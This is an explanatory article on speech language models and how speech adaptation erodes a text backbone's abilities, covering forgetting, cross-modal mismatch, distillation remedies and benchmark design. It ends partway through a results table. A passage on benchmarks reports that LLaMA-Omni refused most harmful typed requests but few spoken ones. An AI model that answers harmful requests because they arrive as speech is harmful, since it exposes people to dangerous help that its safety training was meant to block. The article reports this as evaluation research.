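# Keeping a language model's text abilities when it is trained for speech

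## How a text language model becomes a speech model

A speech language model is a language model that takes in speech, produces speech, or does both. Developers usually start from a finished text language model, called the backbone, and train it further on recordings, because far more text exists than transcribed speech and most of the knowledge a voice assistant needs is in the text. This further training, called speech adaptation, can make the backbone worse at following instructions, recalling facts, reasoning, and refusing harmful requests.

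### What the backbone brings with it

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to maximize the probabilities it gives to the tokens that actually come next in a huge body of text. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

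Base models continue text, which is different from answering. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows a small base model treating an instruction as the opening of a passage to complete. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) describe a subtler case in *Position*. Textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer to explain the mistake, so a base model may continue a multiple-choice question with a wrong option and an explanation of why it is wrong, which is a good continuation by the standard of next-token prediction.

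Post-training turns the base model into an instruct model. It usually begins with instruction tuning, which still trains the model to predict the next token, but on examples that pair an instruction with a good response. Special markers separate the two, and only the response counts towards the loss, the error that training reduces. In preference training, developers supply two responses to the same prompt and adjust the weights to make the better response more likely relative to the worse one. Reinforcement learning often follows and makes high-scoring answers more likely.

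Developers teach safety behaviour the same way, by including harmful requests in the instruction data with refusals as the responses. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes this method. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of Olmo 3, an openly documented model, on harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and had another language model judge the replies. Instruction tuning alone cut the rate of unsafe answers from the base model's 39.0% to 3.0%, and the finished instruct model's rate was 3.9%.

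Relatively little training produced that drop. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. The model learns to refuse and to follow instructions late, after learning mostly other things, and speech adaptation then adds another round of training.

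### How speech gets in

Suppose a user asks aloud, "How long should I boil an egg?" The question lasts about two seconds and makes roughly eight text tokens.

In one common design, a speech encoder turns the recording into a series of vectors, several for each second of sound. The encoder is a separate network, often one first trained for speech recognition. A connector (also called an adapter or projector) then shortens the series where necessary and maps each vector into the space the backbone uses for text tokens. The backbone receives these vectors in place of the question's words, next to any written instructions, and writes its answer as text. Connectors range from a single linear layer to small networks that compress a recording of any length into a fixed number of vectors (Arora, Chang and colleagues, *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, 2025). In Alibaba's current model,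 each vector covers 160 milliseconds, so the egg question becomes about a dozen vectors (*Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, 2026).

The connector normally starts from random weights, so it has to be trained. Developers choose whether to train anything else. Many freeze both the encoder and the backbone, leaving their weights unchanged; *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) describes this as frequent practice. *Freeze-Omni* (2024) trained the encoder and connector together, then a short learned prompt, and kept the backbone frozen throughout. In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025), Cuervo, Seto and colleagues instead froze the encoder and trained the connector and the backbone.

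The other design represents speech as a string of discrete codes, called speech tokens. A speech tokeniser cuts the recording into short stretches and replaces each with an entry from a fixed codebook. Developers add these tokens to the backbone's vocabulary, and the backbone then reads and predicts them as it does words. *GLM-4-Voice* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a Chinese and English chatbot that works this way. Its tokeniser produces 12.5 tokens a second, so the egg question becomes 25 tokens.

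Here the backbone can hardly stay unchanged, because each new code needs its own input vector and output weight, and the layers in between have to learn which codes follow which. Zeng and colleagues continued pretraining their backbone on a trillion tokens, 30% of them plain text. Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Training*, made more limited changes when they added 10,000 speech tokens to a Llama 3.2 instruct model. They fully trained the input and output layers and the last five self-attention layers (the layers that relate tokens to one another), and used LoRA, small trainable additions to existing weight matrices, for self-attention.

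Hsiao and colleagues started with an instruct model, so speech training could damage its assistant behavior. Zeng and colleagues started with a base model, which had little of that behavior to lose, but they had to train it to act as an assistant afterwards.

### How speech gets out

A backbone with speech tokens in its vocabulary can produce the spoken answer itself. GLM-4-Voice alternates between 13 text tokens and 26 speech tokens. The 26 speech tokens last about two seconds, which is less time than it takes to say the 13 text tokens, so the text stays ahead of the speech and guides it. A separate module, which doesn't choose the words, then converts the speech tokens into a waveform. For the egg question, the backbone would write the first few words of its reply, produce the speech tokens for the start of those words, and keep alternating between text and speech.

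This arrangement uses one set of weights for two prediction tasks. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Speech-to-Text LLM Capabilities in Speech-to-Speech Generation*, warn that learning to generate speech in the same stream as text can weaken a backbone's understanding, reasoning and instruction following.

The alternative is a separate speech decoder. Qwen3.5-Omni has a Thinker, which writes the text of the answer, and a Talker, a second network that generates speech tokens from this text and the Thinker's internal representations. Hu and colleagues attached a decoder of about two billion parameters to Phi-4-MM, a model that already accepted speech and answered in text. The decoder takes in the backbone's internal state from about two-thirds of the way through its layers, and the text computation continues unchanged through the rest. Training changed only the decoder and its prediction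 heads, while the encoder, connector and backbone stayed frozen. This preserves the text abilities Phi-4-MM had when the decoder was added, which was after its own speech adaptation.

### The training tasks and the cascade

Three tasks recur in speech adaptation, and Hsiao and colleagues trained on them one after another. For speech recognition, the model gets a written instruction and a recording and must produce the transcript. Speech synthesis uses the same pairs in reverse. The model gets a written sentence and produces each word first as text and then as speech tokens. Without this word-by-word alternation, training often failed to converge. For spoken question answering, the model gets only the recorded question. It transcribes the question, writes the answer, and then repeats the answer with speech tokens after each word. Recordings of real conversations are scarce and noisy, so developers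 commonly make the speech for question-answering data by running text datasets through a synthesiser.

A model that transcribes a spoken question before answering it closely resembles an older arrangement, the cascade. In a cascade, a speech recogniser turns the question into text, an ordinary text model answers, and a speech synthesiser reads the answer out. The text model needs no further training, so given a correct transcript, it answers or refuses just as it would if the user had typed the question. Hu and colleagues still describe the cascade as the dominant approach to spoken conversation in 2026. Its drawbacks are that recognition errors pass into the text model, several systems have to run in series, and the transcript loses the speaker's tone.

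The cascade is also a good baseline for measuring the effect of speech adaptation, provided that it has the same backbone as the speech model under test. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) reports that the speech model Ultravox scored 70.5% on a test of commonsense questions, while a cascade with a Qwen2.5 backbone scored 79.3%. But when Billa built a cascade around Llama 3.1, the backbone inside Ultravox, the two systems' error rates were statistically indistinguishable. Most of the gap therefore came from the difference between the two text models rather than from speech adaptation.

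In Billa's tests, open speech models mostly did not beat cascades even where hearing the audio should help because the words alone do not settle the answer. On naming the emotion in lines from the television series *Friends*, three open speech models scored between 30.2% and 43.6%, while the Qwen2.5 cascade, working from transcripts, scored 51.8%. Mismatched backbones make this comparison harder to interpret too, and newer models may do better, but a model can evidently have access to the sound and make poor use of it.

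### Why the backbone is at risk

Speech data cover fewer subjects than text. Cuervo and colleagues sorted samples from several collections into 64 subject areas. A text corpus of the kind used for pretraining covered many of them, while two of the largest public speech collections, one of read speech and one of conversational speech, were concentrated in a few. If no training example concerns a subject, the loss doesn't measure whether the model is getting worse at it. The weights behind that knowledge can then change while the model improves at read and conversational speech. Researchers call the resulting damage to behaviour on text input "forgetting".

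Speech also takes many more tokens than text. In the data of Cuervo and colleagues, one text token lasts about 320 milliseconds when spoken, or roughly three tokens a second. Speech tokens typically come at 25 a second, according to Alibaba's *Fun-Audio-Chat Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model that groups them in fives before they reach the backbone. Some tokenisers produce many more because they use several codes for each moment of audio. In *Unlocking Speech-Text Compositional Powers* (2026), Du, Zhang and colleagues give the example of "How are you", which takes at most five text tokens but between 60 and 200 speech tokens. Each speech token therefore carries very little meaning, and a training run with a given number of tokens contains far less language when the data is speech.

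Speech data alone are unlikely to teach the model again whatever it forgets, because they contain far less language than text pretraining does. At 320 milliseconds per text token, a million hours of speech contain the equivalent of about 11 billion tokens. Matching the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining would take more than 500 million hours. Qwen3.5-Omni's developers report over 100 million hours of audio-visual data, which would be about a fifth of that even if all of it were speech.

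### What good speech behaviour means

A voice assistant has to do more than read a text model's answers aloud. If that were its only job, the obvious choice would be to leave the backbone unchanged. Du and colleagues divide the information in speech into content, which a transcript can usually capture; prosody, meaning pitch, rhythm, loudness and intonation; and timbre, the character of a particular voice. They then distinguish between requests that a text model could already handle, requests to interpret a recording, such as identifying which word the speaker stressed, and requests to speak in a certain way.

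Good speech behaviour includes hearing tone and emphasis and letting them affect the answer. A sarcastic "great" calls for a different reply from a sincere one. The usual training does little to teach this, because a sentence has the same transcript whether the speaker is cheerful or furious, so a model can learn to transcribe speech well while ignoring tone. The model should also speak with a pace and feeling that suit the moment or that the user has asked for.

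Finally, the answer should suit a listener. A text model might reply to the egg question with a table of times for soft, medium and hard yolks, which is easy to read on a screen but tedious to hear. Zeng and colleagues shortened long responses in their conversational training data, removed material unsuitable for reading aloud, and left out code and mathematics. Arora and colleagues note that speech training sets made from text instructions often contain answers in written formats such as markdown.

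This last requirement means that the backbone should not preserve all of its text behavior. If it answered every spoken question exactly as it answers typed ones, it would have forgotten nothing, but it would still recite the table. Remedies for forgetting should therefore preserve the model's facts, reasoning and refusals while still letting it learn to answer differently when the user is listening.

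## Two ways a speech model falls short of its text backbone

A speech model can answer a spoken question worse than its text backbone answers the same question in writing. One possible reason is forgetting, which also makes the model worse at typed questions. Another is that the model still answers typed questions well but fails to use that ability on spoken ones. Cuervo and colleagues call this gap between typed and spoken input cross-modal misalignment, also known as speech-text mismatch. A remedy for forgetting can leave the mismatch unchanged, so it helps to measure the two separately.

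### The two definitions

Both definitions compare the probabilities a model gives to the next token, before it has written any answer. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which expresses how far a distribution $B$ departs from a distribution $A$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A \,\|\, B) = \sum_x A(x)\,\ln\frac{A(x)}{B(x)}$$

Here $x$ runs over all possible next tokens. The divergence is zero when $A$ and $B$ are identical, and it grows when $B$ gives little probability to tokens that are likely under $A$. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Swapping $A$ and $B$ generally changes the result.

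Forgetting, $F$, and mismatch, $M$, are then

$$F = \sum_{w} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q_\phi(w_{i+1} \mid w_{\le i}) \,\|\, P_\theta(w_{i+1} \mid w_{\le i})\big)$$

$$M = \sum_{(w,c)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(w_{i+1} \mid w_{\le i}) \,\|\, P_\theta(w_{i+1} \mid c_{\le i})\big)$$

Here $Q_\phi$ is the original backbone, with weights $\phi$, and $P_\theta$ is the speech-adapted model, with weights $\theta$. The letter $w$ stands for a written passage, $w_{\le i}$ for its tokens up to position $i$, and $w_{i+1}$ for the next token. The letter $c$ stands for the same passage with speech in place of some or all of the text. The sums in principle run over language in general, but Cuervo and colleagues used test passages from FineWeb-Edu, a broad collection of web text, and made the spoken versions with a synthesiser. Forgetting compares the two models on the same written input, while mismatch compares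 $P_\theta$'s predictions on written and spoken input.

Suppose a passage begins "For a soft yolk, boil the egg for", and the only possible next words are "six" and "ten". The backbone gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. After speech adaptation, the model gives them 0.6 and 0.4 when it reads the passage, and 0.5 each when it hears the passage. Then

$$F = 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.6} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4} \approx 0.092 \text{ nats}$$

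$$M = 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.020 \text{ nats}$$

Forgetting is more than four times as large as mismatch here, but it harms accuracy less. On typed input, "six" is still the more likely word, so a multiple-choice test would show no loss. On spoken input, the model is equally likely to choose either word.

The formulas also count some changes that aren't losses. $F$ rises whenever the model's behaviour on text changes, including when it improves. $M$ rises when the model gives a listener a shorter answer than it would give a reader, or responds to a sarcastic tone that the transcript doesn't show. This matters little for the base models that Cuervo and colleagues worked with, which continue passages, but some mismatch is desirable in a finished voice assistant.

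*Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines a further shortfall, which neither formula covers, for when the model has to speak. It is the model's accuracy when it answers spoken questions in text only, minus the accuracy of the text it produces when it generates speech at the same time.

### How well the two measures predict accuracy

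Cuervo and colleagues made many speech models from the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, a text model with three billion parameters. The training sequences alternated between written stretches of 10 to 30 words and spoken stretches of 5 to 15 words, and the models were trained to predict the written tokens. The researchers varied the training objective, the amount of training (2 to 12 billion tokens) and the data. Some models were trained on natural speech from audiobooks and conversations, which covers few subjects, and others on synthetic readings of FineWeb-Edu. The researchers then gave each model six multiple-choice tests of knowledge, reasoning and language understanding, in written and spoken form.

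Among the models trained on natural speech, mismatch accounted for 75% of the variation in accuracy on spoken questions (cross-validated R² = 0.75), and forgetting accounted for 74% on written questions. To cross-validate, the team predicted each model's score from a line fitted to all the others.

Models with more mismatch also tended to forget more, so the team tested how much each measure explained that the other did not. After controlling for forgetting, mismatch explained 56% of the remaining variation in speech scores, while forgetting explained only 5% after controlling for mismatch. In the same tests on text scores, forgetting explained 32% of the remaining variation and mismatch explained none. This is good evidence that mismatch and forgetting are distinct, rather than two measures of the same general damage.

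But the extra forgetting had little effect on average text scores. The two findings are compatible because R² measures how closely the points follow a line, regardless of its slope. The slope may be shallow partly because, as in the egg example, a multiple-choice score changes only when a different option becomes the most probable, and probabilities can change a lot before that happens.

The link between mismatch and speech accuracy also has an exception. A model trained on the broad synthetic data with the ordinary objective did better on spoken questions than other models with less mismatch. Low mismatch means that a model treats speech and text alike, but it can still handle some subjects badly in both.

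### Training the speech model to imitate its backbone

The ordinary objective is to predict the word that actually came next in the recording. On natural speech, this objective made mismatch worse the longer training ran. Cuervo and colleagues compared it with distillation, which trains a model to match the output probabilities of a teacher. Their teacher is the unchanged backbone. The backbone reads the passage as text, the model in training receives the version with speech, and the loss is

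$$L_{\mathrm{DIST}} = \sum_{(w,c)}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q_\phi(w_{i+1} \mid w_{\le i}) \,\|\, P_\theta(w_{i+1} \mid c_{\le i})\big)$$

at every position where the next token is text. In the egg example this comes to about 0.193 nats, which is more than forgetting and mismatch combined, because divergences don't add up as distances do. If the speaker in the recording happened to say "ten", the ordinary objective would push the probability of "ten" up towards 1. Distillation would push it down towards 0.2.

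The loss reduces mismatch directly by pulling the model's predictions on speech towards the backbone's predictions on text. It also reduces forgetting, though less directly. Where the context so far is mostly written, the loss is nearly the same as $F$. The targets are also predictions that the backbone already makes, so training on audiobooks no longer teaches the model to expect audiobook language everywhere.

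The experiments support this, more strongly for mismatch than for forgetting. The more weight distillation had in the objective, the less mismatch remained. Cuervo and colleagues fitted the curve $M = E + B\,D^{-\beta}$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $B$ and $\beta$ describe how fast mismatch falls, and $E$ is a floor that more of the same data cannot lower. On natural speech the floor was 0.32 when distillation had a quarter of the weight and 0.13 when it had all the weight. On the broad synthetic speech it was 0.04. By the same fit, a model would need about 268 billion tokens to come within 5% of that floor, and they trained on 12 billion. Forgetting was lower with distillation than without it, but it still rose slowly during training.

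The difference between 0.13 and 0.04 comes from the subjects that natural speech leaves out. Synthesising an entire web corpus would cover those subjects, but it would be expensive and the voices would be much less expressive than real speech. SALAD, the method that Cuervo and colleagues built on these results, first distils on natural speech and then adds a small amount of synthetic speech where the mismatch is greatest. It sorts web passages into 128 clusters by meaning, synthesises a sample from each and measures the distillation loss on that sample. It then draws more passages from each cluster in proportion to the cluster's size times its loss to the fifth power. If two clusters are the same size and one has twice the loss, it supplies 32 times as many passages. The team first discarded 19 clusters that the synthesiser read badly, many of them full of citations and web addresses.

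For the 3-billion-parameter model, this second stage used roughly 1,400 hours of synthetic speech, equal to 1% of the natural speech, and raised average accuracy on spoken questions from 68.5% to 72.0%. A cascade with the same backbone scored 73.8%. Choosing by mismatch beat choosing at random mainly on technical subjects. It scored 76.7% against 71.9% on the science questions of OpenBookQA, but the two methods were almost equal on story endings and everyday physical reasoning. SALAD drew most on the molecular biology cluster. Focusing harder on the worst clusters did worse than even random choice at all but the smallest budgets.

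On typed questions, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter SALAD models scored slightly above their backbones, by 0.5 and 0.9 points on average. Cuervo and colleagues attribute this to distillation, but training on plain text may explain much of it. About a third of the training batches were plain text, added to prevent forgetting, and in their controlled comparison distillation improved text scores only a little.

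Distillation can also repair an assistant that has already been adapted for speech. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models*, started with Qwen2.5-Omni, a speech model from Alibaba, and used the instruct model Qwen2.5-7B as its teacher. They trained on about 45,000 spoken questions and 22,000 typed ones, and tested on VoiceBench, a collection of tests for voice assistants. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 75.08 on spoken questions. Training on the data set's own reference answers, with speech input alone, lowered the score to 71.25. Replacing those answers with the teacher's raised it to 75.66, and adding the teacher's full probabilities raised it by only another 0.1. Evidently, it mattered much more that the targets came from a closely related model than that they included every probability.

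Adding the typed questions raised the speech score further, to 77.19, and the text score from 78.60 to 79.86. The score for following precise written instructions, which had fallen from 59.70 to 57.50 without the typed questions, rose to 61.60. Matching the teacher on speech therefore doesn't guarantee that every text ability survives, and it seems safer to distil on typed input as well.

Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result from a similar method in *X-OPD*. Training the newer Qwen3-Omni on answers written by its text counterpart widened its shortfall on both typed and spoken input, while distillation on the model's own answers narrowed it on both. The two teams used different models and different questions, so it's hard to say which difference explains the opposite results. Still, training on a fixed set of teacher answers does not reliably reduce the shortfall.

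### A frozen backbone that does badly on speech

When the backbone stays frozen, as in Freeze-Omni, $P_\theta$ and $Q_\phi$ are identical on text, so forgetting is zero regardless of performance on speech. Wang and colleagues report a VoiceBench score of 79.14 for Freeze-Omni's backbone on typed questions and 54.72 for Freeze-Omni itself on spoken ones. They give no score for Freeze-Omni on typed questions, so the claim that it forgot nothing rests only on its design. If the claim holds, the whole 24-point drop is due to mismatch. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell from 82.86% to 30.98%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

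Freeze-Omni shows why it helps to measure forgetting and mismatch separately. Its backbone is frozen, so a measure of forgetting alone would give it a perfect score, while the total shortfall on speech alone would suggest that it had lost a great deal of knowledge. Together, the two separate measurements point to the encoder, the connector and their training as the likely source of the fault. With a frozen backbone, the distillation loss is the mismatch, because the model and its teacher make the same predictions on text.

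A model with a frozen backbone can still understand speech well. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a model called AlignChat, which also has a frozen backbone. It averaged 77.57% on two spoken tests, while the backbone averaged 77.70% on the written versions.

Some of the mismatch comes from ordinary speech recognition errors. In the tests of Cuervo and colleagues, even a cascade with the unmodified 7-billion-parameter backbone lost 2.2 points when questions were spoken instead of typed, while the SALAD model of that size lost 6.2. How much recognition errors matter depends on the task. Billa examined the errors that Ultravox shared with a cascade built on the same backbone. In sorting news stories by topic, both systems had transcribed the words correctly in 81% of the shared errors, so those errors come from the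 backbone rather than from forgetting or mismatch. In judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, 66% of the shared errors involved a faulty transcript, since losing a single "not" can reverse the meaning.

### Whether "catastrophic forgetting" is the right name

Researchers have used "catastrophic forgetting" since the late 1980s for the severe loss of earlier skills when a neural network trains on something new. Wang and colleagues apply the term to speech models, but in their own results forgetting is often the smaller part of the problem. They give typed and spoken scores for five models. In three of these, switching from typed to spoken input lowered the score more than forgetting did, measured as the drop from the backbone to the adapted model on typed input. For LLaMA-Omni, the switch to speech lowered the score by 37 points and forgetting lowered it by 7. Forgetting was the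 larger part in the two models that did best on speech, whose total shortfall was much smaller.

A model can fail on spoken questions about facts it can recall when the questions are typed. Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Speech Access After Text Updates with Frozen Affine Fields*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni on 14,267 facts in text form only. It then answered 91.9% of typed questions correctly, but only 15.2% when a synthesiser read the same questions aloud. Mishearing probably explains some of this gap, because the questions depend on names, but it can't easily explain all of it. The team took the model's internal state at the end of each of 600 spoken questions and looked for the most similar state among the typed versions. They found the right match 50.3% of the time, compared with 0.17% by chance, so the states held a good deal of information about which question was being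 asked. They then added a small learned correction to one internal state, without changing any weights. This recovered a substantial part of the missing answers, including answers to questions that weren't used to learn the correction.

*Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split inside SpiritLM, a speech model with a Llama 2 backbone. The researchers added noise to the model's representation of the subject in prompts such as "The capital of Italy is", where the subject is Italy. They then restored the original activity in one part of the network at a time and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. On written prompts, the parts that mattered for recovery were nearly the same as in the backbone. On spoken prompts, the effects were much weaker, though some remained in similar places. This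 suggests that speech fails to trigger a recall mechanism that still works. The experiment cannot show that SpiritLM kept all its facts, because it used only prompts that the model already answered correctly or nearly so.

The loss on typed input is forgetting by definition, but a lower score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that scores often drop because the model's ability to apply its knowledge to a task is disrupted, while the knowledge itself remains.

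Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, show how this can happen. They trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies and then only on new biographies, whose answers resembled those of the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those biographies, and then slowly declined. The early updates had moved the internal representations of all the facts in one common direction, towards the new answers. This shift blocked recall of the first set but left its facts distinguishable from one another. Once the model had learned the new facts individually, the shift became a hindrance and training reversed it. But changes specific to individual facts kept building up and did lasting damage. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored recall of old facts.

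These experiments involved only text. Training a model to produce speech tokens might cause a similar common shift, since those tokens occupy a separate part of the vocabulary, but this is conjecture. The distillation results of Wang and colleagues offer a more direct hint. Qwen2.5-Omni had lost 4.2 points on typed questions relative to its text counterpart, and training on fewer than 70,000 examples recovered 1.3 of them. A data set that small can hardly have retaught the model much about the world, so some of the knowledge that seemed lost was probably still there. "Catastrophic forgetting" is therefore a poor name for most of the shortfall on speech. For typed input, the term implies that the loss is permanent, which few experiments have tested.

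### Music as a test of forgetting through text and audio

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that models lose knowledge more easily when they learned it from text than from audio. They trained four models to answer questions about pieces of music, sometimes from a recording and sometimes from a written description. They then trained the models on wrong answers for both kinds of input and measured how similar the models' answers were to the correct ones. In Qwen2-Audio, the similarity score fell by 0.289 with descriptions and by 0.235 with recordings. It also fell more with descriptions in the other three models.

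The experiment measured how well the models kept the skill of answering from a recording or a description. It is not evidence about stored facts, because the model could work out each answer from the recording or description that came with the question, and the 500 test items were not in the training data.

The two skills also started at different levels. Before the training on wrong answers, Qwen2-Audio scored 0.773 with descriptions and 0.719 with recordings. Subtracting the losses leaves both at 0.484, and in each of the other three models the two final scores are also within about 0.003 of each other. Liu and colleagues adjusted for how much each skill had improved in the first round of training, but not for the level it had reached. The score with descriptions may have fallen further simply because it started higher and both scores ended at about the same level.

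In the control experiment closest to the situation of a voice assistant, a synthesiser read the descriptions aloud. Scores before the wrong answers were practically equal for the written and spoken versions. The losses were 0.302 for written descriptions and 0.292 for spoken ones, which is not a statistically significant difference, though the probability of the correct answer still fell somewhat less for speech. The study's main contrast is therefore between music and descriptions of music, and it gives little reason to think that a model forgets spoken and written language at different rates.

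## Measuring how much text ability survives

To measure how much ability a model has lost through speech adaptation, researchers need to test it on the same questions in several forms and compare its scores with those of the original backbone. Several published comparisons lack either the matched questions or the original backbone, and the choice of comparison model alone can change the apparent loss by more than ten points.

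### The same questions in every form

Researchers name the test conditions after the forms of the question and answer. In text-to-text, the user types a question and reads the reply. In speech-to-text, the user asks the question aloud and reads the reply, and in speech-to-speech the user also hears the reply. A good test runs the same questions through all three conditions and through two baselines, the backbone before speech adaptation and a cascade that uses this unadapted backbone.

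| System | Question | Answer | What the score gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original backbone | typed | text | the starting level |
| Cascade with that backbone | spoken | text | loss from recognition errors, compared with the backbone |
| Speech model | typed | text | forgetting, compared with the backbone |
| Speech model | spoken | text | mismatch, compared with its own typed score |
| Speech model | spoken | speech | cost of speaking, compared with its own written answers |

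The three losses are differences in accuracy on the same questions rather than divergences, so they add up to the speech model's total shortfall. The last loss, from speaking answers instead of writing them, can be large. *DiffuSpeech* (2026) reports that it was 12.7, 14.6 and 15.1 points for the speech model MinMo on three sets of spoken questions. Transcription errors can cause part of such a loss, since a speech recogniser usually transcribes the spoken answer before a judge scores it.

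A comparison should change only the factor being tested. For its text tests, *Is Text All You Need?* (2026) kept the examples, prompt template, decoding settings, random seeds and answer-extraction rules identical for the original and the adapted model. *MiMo-Audio* (2025) describes a less controlled comparison. Its developers took a text benchmark of long conversations, removed items full of tables, web addresses or mathematical symbols, and turned the rest into speech. In their speech-to-text version the model reads the earlier turns, while in the speech-to-speech version it hears them. A difference between the two scores could therefore come from hearing the earlier turns or from speaking the answer.

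Prompt layout and scoring rules can matter just as much. In *VoiceBench*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested a Llama 3.1 instruct model on OpenBookQA's science questions. It scored 72.5% when the questions were typed and 81.5% when they were spoken and then transcribed by a speech recogniser. Transcription can't add knowledge, so the nine-point difference presumably comes from the layout of the questions or from the rule that extracts the answer letter from the reply.

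Cuervo and colleagues scored the same questions differently, by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. They showed each model up to five solved examples first and reported its score with the prompt format that suited it best. DiVA, a speech model with a Llama backbone, got 40.9% on spoken OpenBookQA by this method but 25.5% in VoiceBench, about what guessing would give. Qwen2-Audio scored lower by this method, with 39.6% against 49.5% in VoiceBench. Because the scoring methods differ and the two teams also used different synthetic voices, a score from one paper is a poor baseline for a score from another.

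Testing with synthetic voices can also inflate a model's score. Chen and colleagues took 200 questions that people had recorded on their own devices and made a synthetic version of each. On a five-point scale, the speech model VITA scored 2.15 on the real recordings and 3.21 on the synthetic ones, while the cascade scored 4.04 and 4.22.

### What the common benchmarks measure and miss

MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. It can show whether a model has lost knowledge and, to some extent, reasoning ability. But each question only requires choosing among four options, so the score doesn't measure whether the model can follow an instruction, refuse a harmful request or hold a conversation.

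IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format. It doesn't test whether the answer is true or useful, and some of its formats make no sense when spoken. For their spoken version, Chen and colleagues kept only the 345 instructions that had fewer than 50 words and that a person could reasonably say aloud.

LLaMA-Omni's results show why a test of text retention should cover both knowledge and instruction following. Its backbone is the same Llama 3.1 model that Chen and colleagues used in their cascade, so the comparison is fair. On typed OpenBookQA, LLaMA-Omni scored 79.3%, within the range of the backbone's own two scores. It lost about 7 points on MMSU, which draws its questions from a harder version of MMLU. On typed IFEval, which tests instruction following, it fell from 76.7% to 51.0%, so knowledge tests alone would have missed most of the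 damage. LLaMA-Omni also refused 98% of harmful requests in writing but 11% in speech, a gap that typed tests alone would not have revealed.

VoiceBench combines seven sets of questions: two of open-ended questions, one of factual questions in 11 accents, two of multiple-choice questions, IFEval, and a set of harmful requests. Each question exists in typed and spoken form, so the benchmark is well suited to separating forgetting from mismatch. However, it scores only the written reply, limits each spoken question to 30 seconds, and leaves out mathematics and coding. It has also become easy for the best models. In *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), which introduces Alibaba's newer speech model, three of the five models compared score between 91.6 and 92.9.

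Two benchmarks are called MMSU. The one in VoiceBench tests knowledge. *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* (2026) uses the other, which has 5,000 questions on 47 tasks and puts much more weight on how people say things.

*URO-Bench* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests speech-to-speech conversation. It has a basic and an advanced track, each with 20 test sets, and covers understanding, reasoning, multi-turn conversation, multiple languages and tone of voice. In its tests, open models handled everyday questions rather well but followed instructions worse than their backbone language models did.

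URO-Bench gives separate scores for the content of the answer, intelligibility (a speech recogniser's error rate on the spoken answer) and sound quality. *CoSTA* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports all three on 12 of the test sets, and a model that does better on one can do worse on another. In English, Step-Audio 2 mini beat Qwen2.5-Omni on sound quality, by 4.53 to 4.28, but trailed it on content, by 63.7 to 72.9. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Step-Audio 2 mini on English speech, its content score rose to 66.6, but the recogniser's error rate also rose, from 6.5% to 10.2%.

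URO-Bench alone can't show where a loss occurs. Kimi-Audio scored 0.57 out of 100 on English mathematics problems, and the recogniser's error rate on its English answers averaged 35%. Perhaps the model couldn't do the arithmetic, or couldn't say the result clearly. Testing it on the same problems in text-to-text and speech-to-text form would show which.

*Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) tests abilities that older benchmarks leave out. It uses 354 conversations in ten languages, each provided as speech and as a transcript that keeps the hesitations and corrections. The model has to remember an earlier fact, follow a standing instruction, stay consistent or adjust when the user changes their mind. Of the six models tested, Meta's Muse-Spark 1.2 did best on transcripts, meeting every requirement in 64.0% of conversations, and worst on speech,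 at 32.4%. Qwen3.8 Omni scored almost the same on both, with 60.9% on transcripts and 60.2% on speech.

Even when the difference is that small, a model may meet different requirements in text and in speech, because those it meets only in text can cancel out those it meets only in speech. Researchers should therefore compare the results item by item. For the two models that lost the most, replacing the earlier spoken turns with the model's own transcripts helped more than replacing the latest turn, so single-question tests probably understate the problem. The benchmark has no scores for the original backbones, so it measures mismatch but not forgetting.

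*S³-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific voice assistants, compares speech models with their text backbones. Nearly every speech model scored below its backbone, MiMo-Audio and VITA-Audio by more than 10% and the others by more than 5%. The backbones got typed questions, so the gap includes errors from mishearing as well as any loss of text ability. Many of the questions depend on technical terms and abbreviations, which are easy to mishear.

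### Splitting the shortfall of four released models

Cuervo and colleagues tested released speech models on typed and spoken versions of the six multiple-choice sets they had used for their own models. Subtracting the loss on typed questions from the total loss gives the loss that appears only when the questions are spoken.

| Model | Accuracy on speech (%) | Total shortfall (points) | Already lost on text | Added by speech |
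|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | 63.4 | 20.1 | 13.6 | 6.5 |
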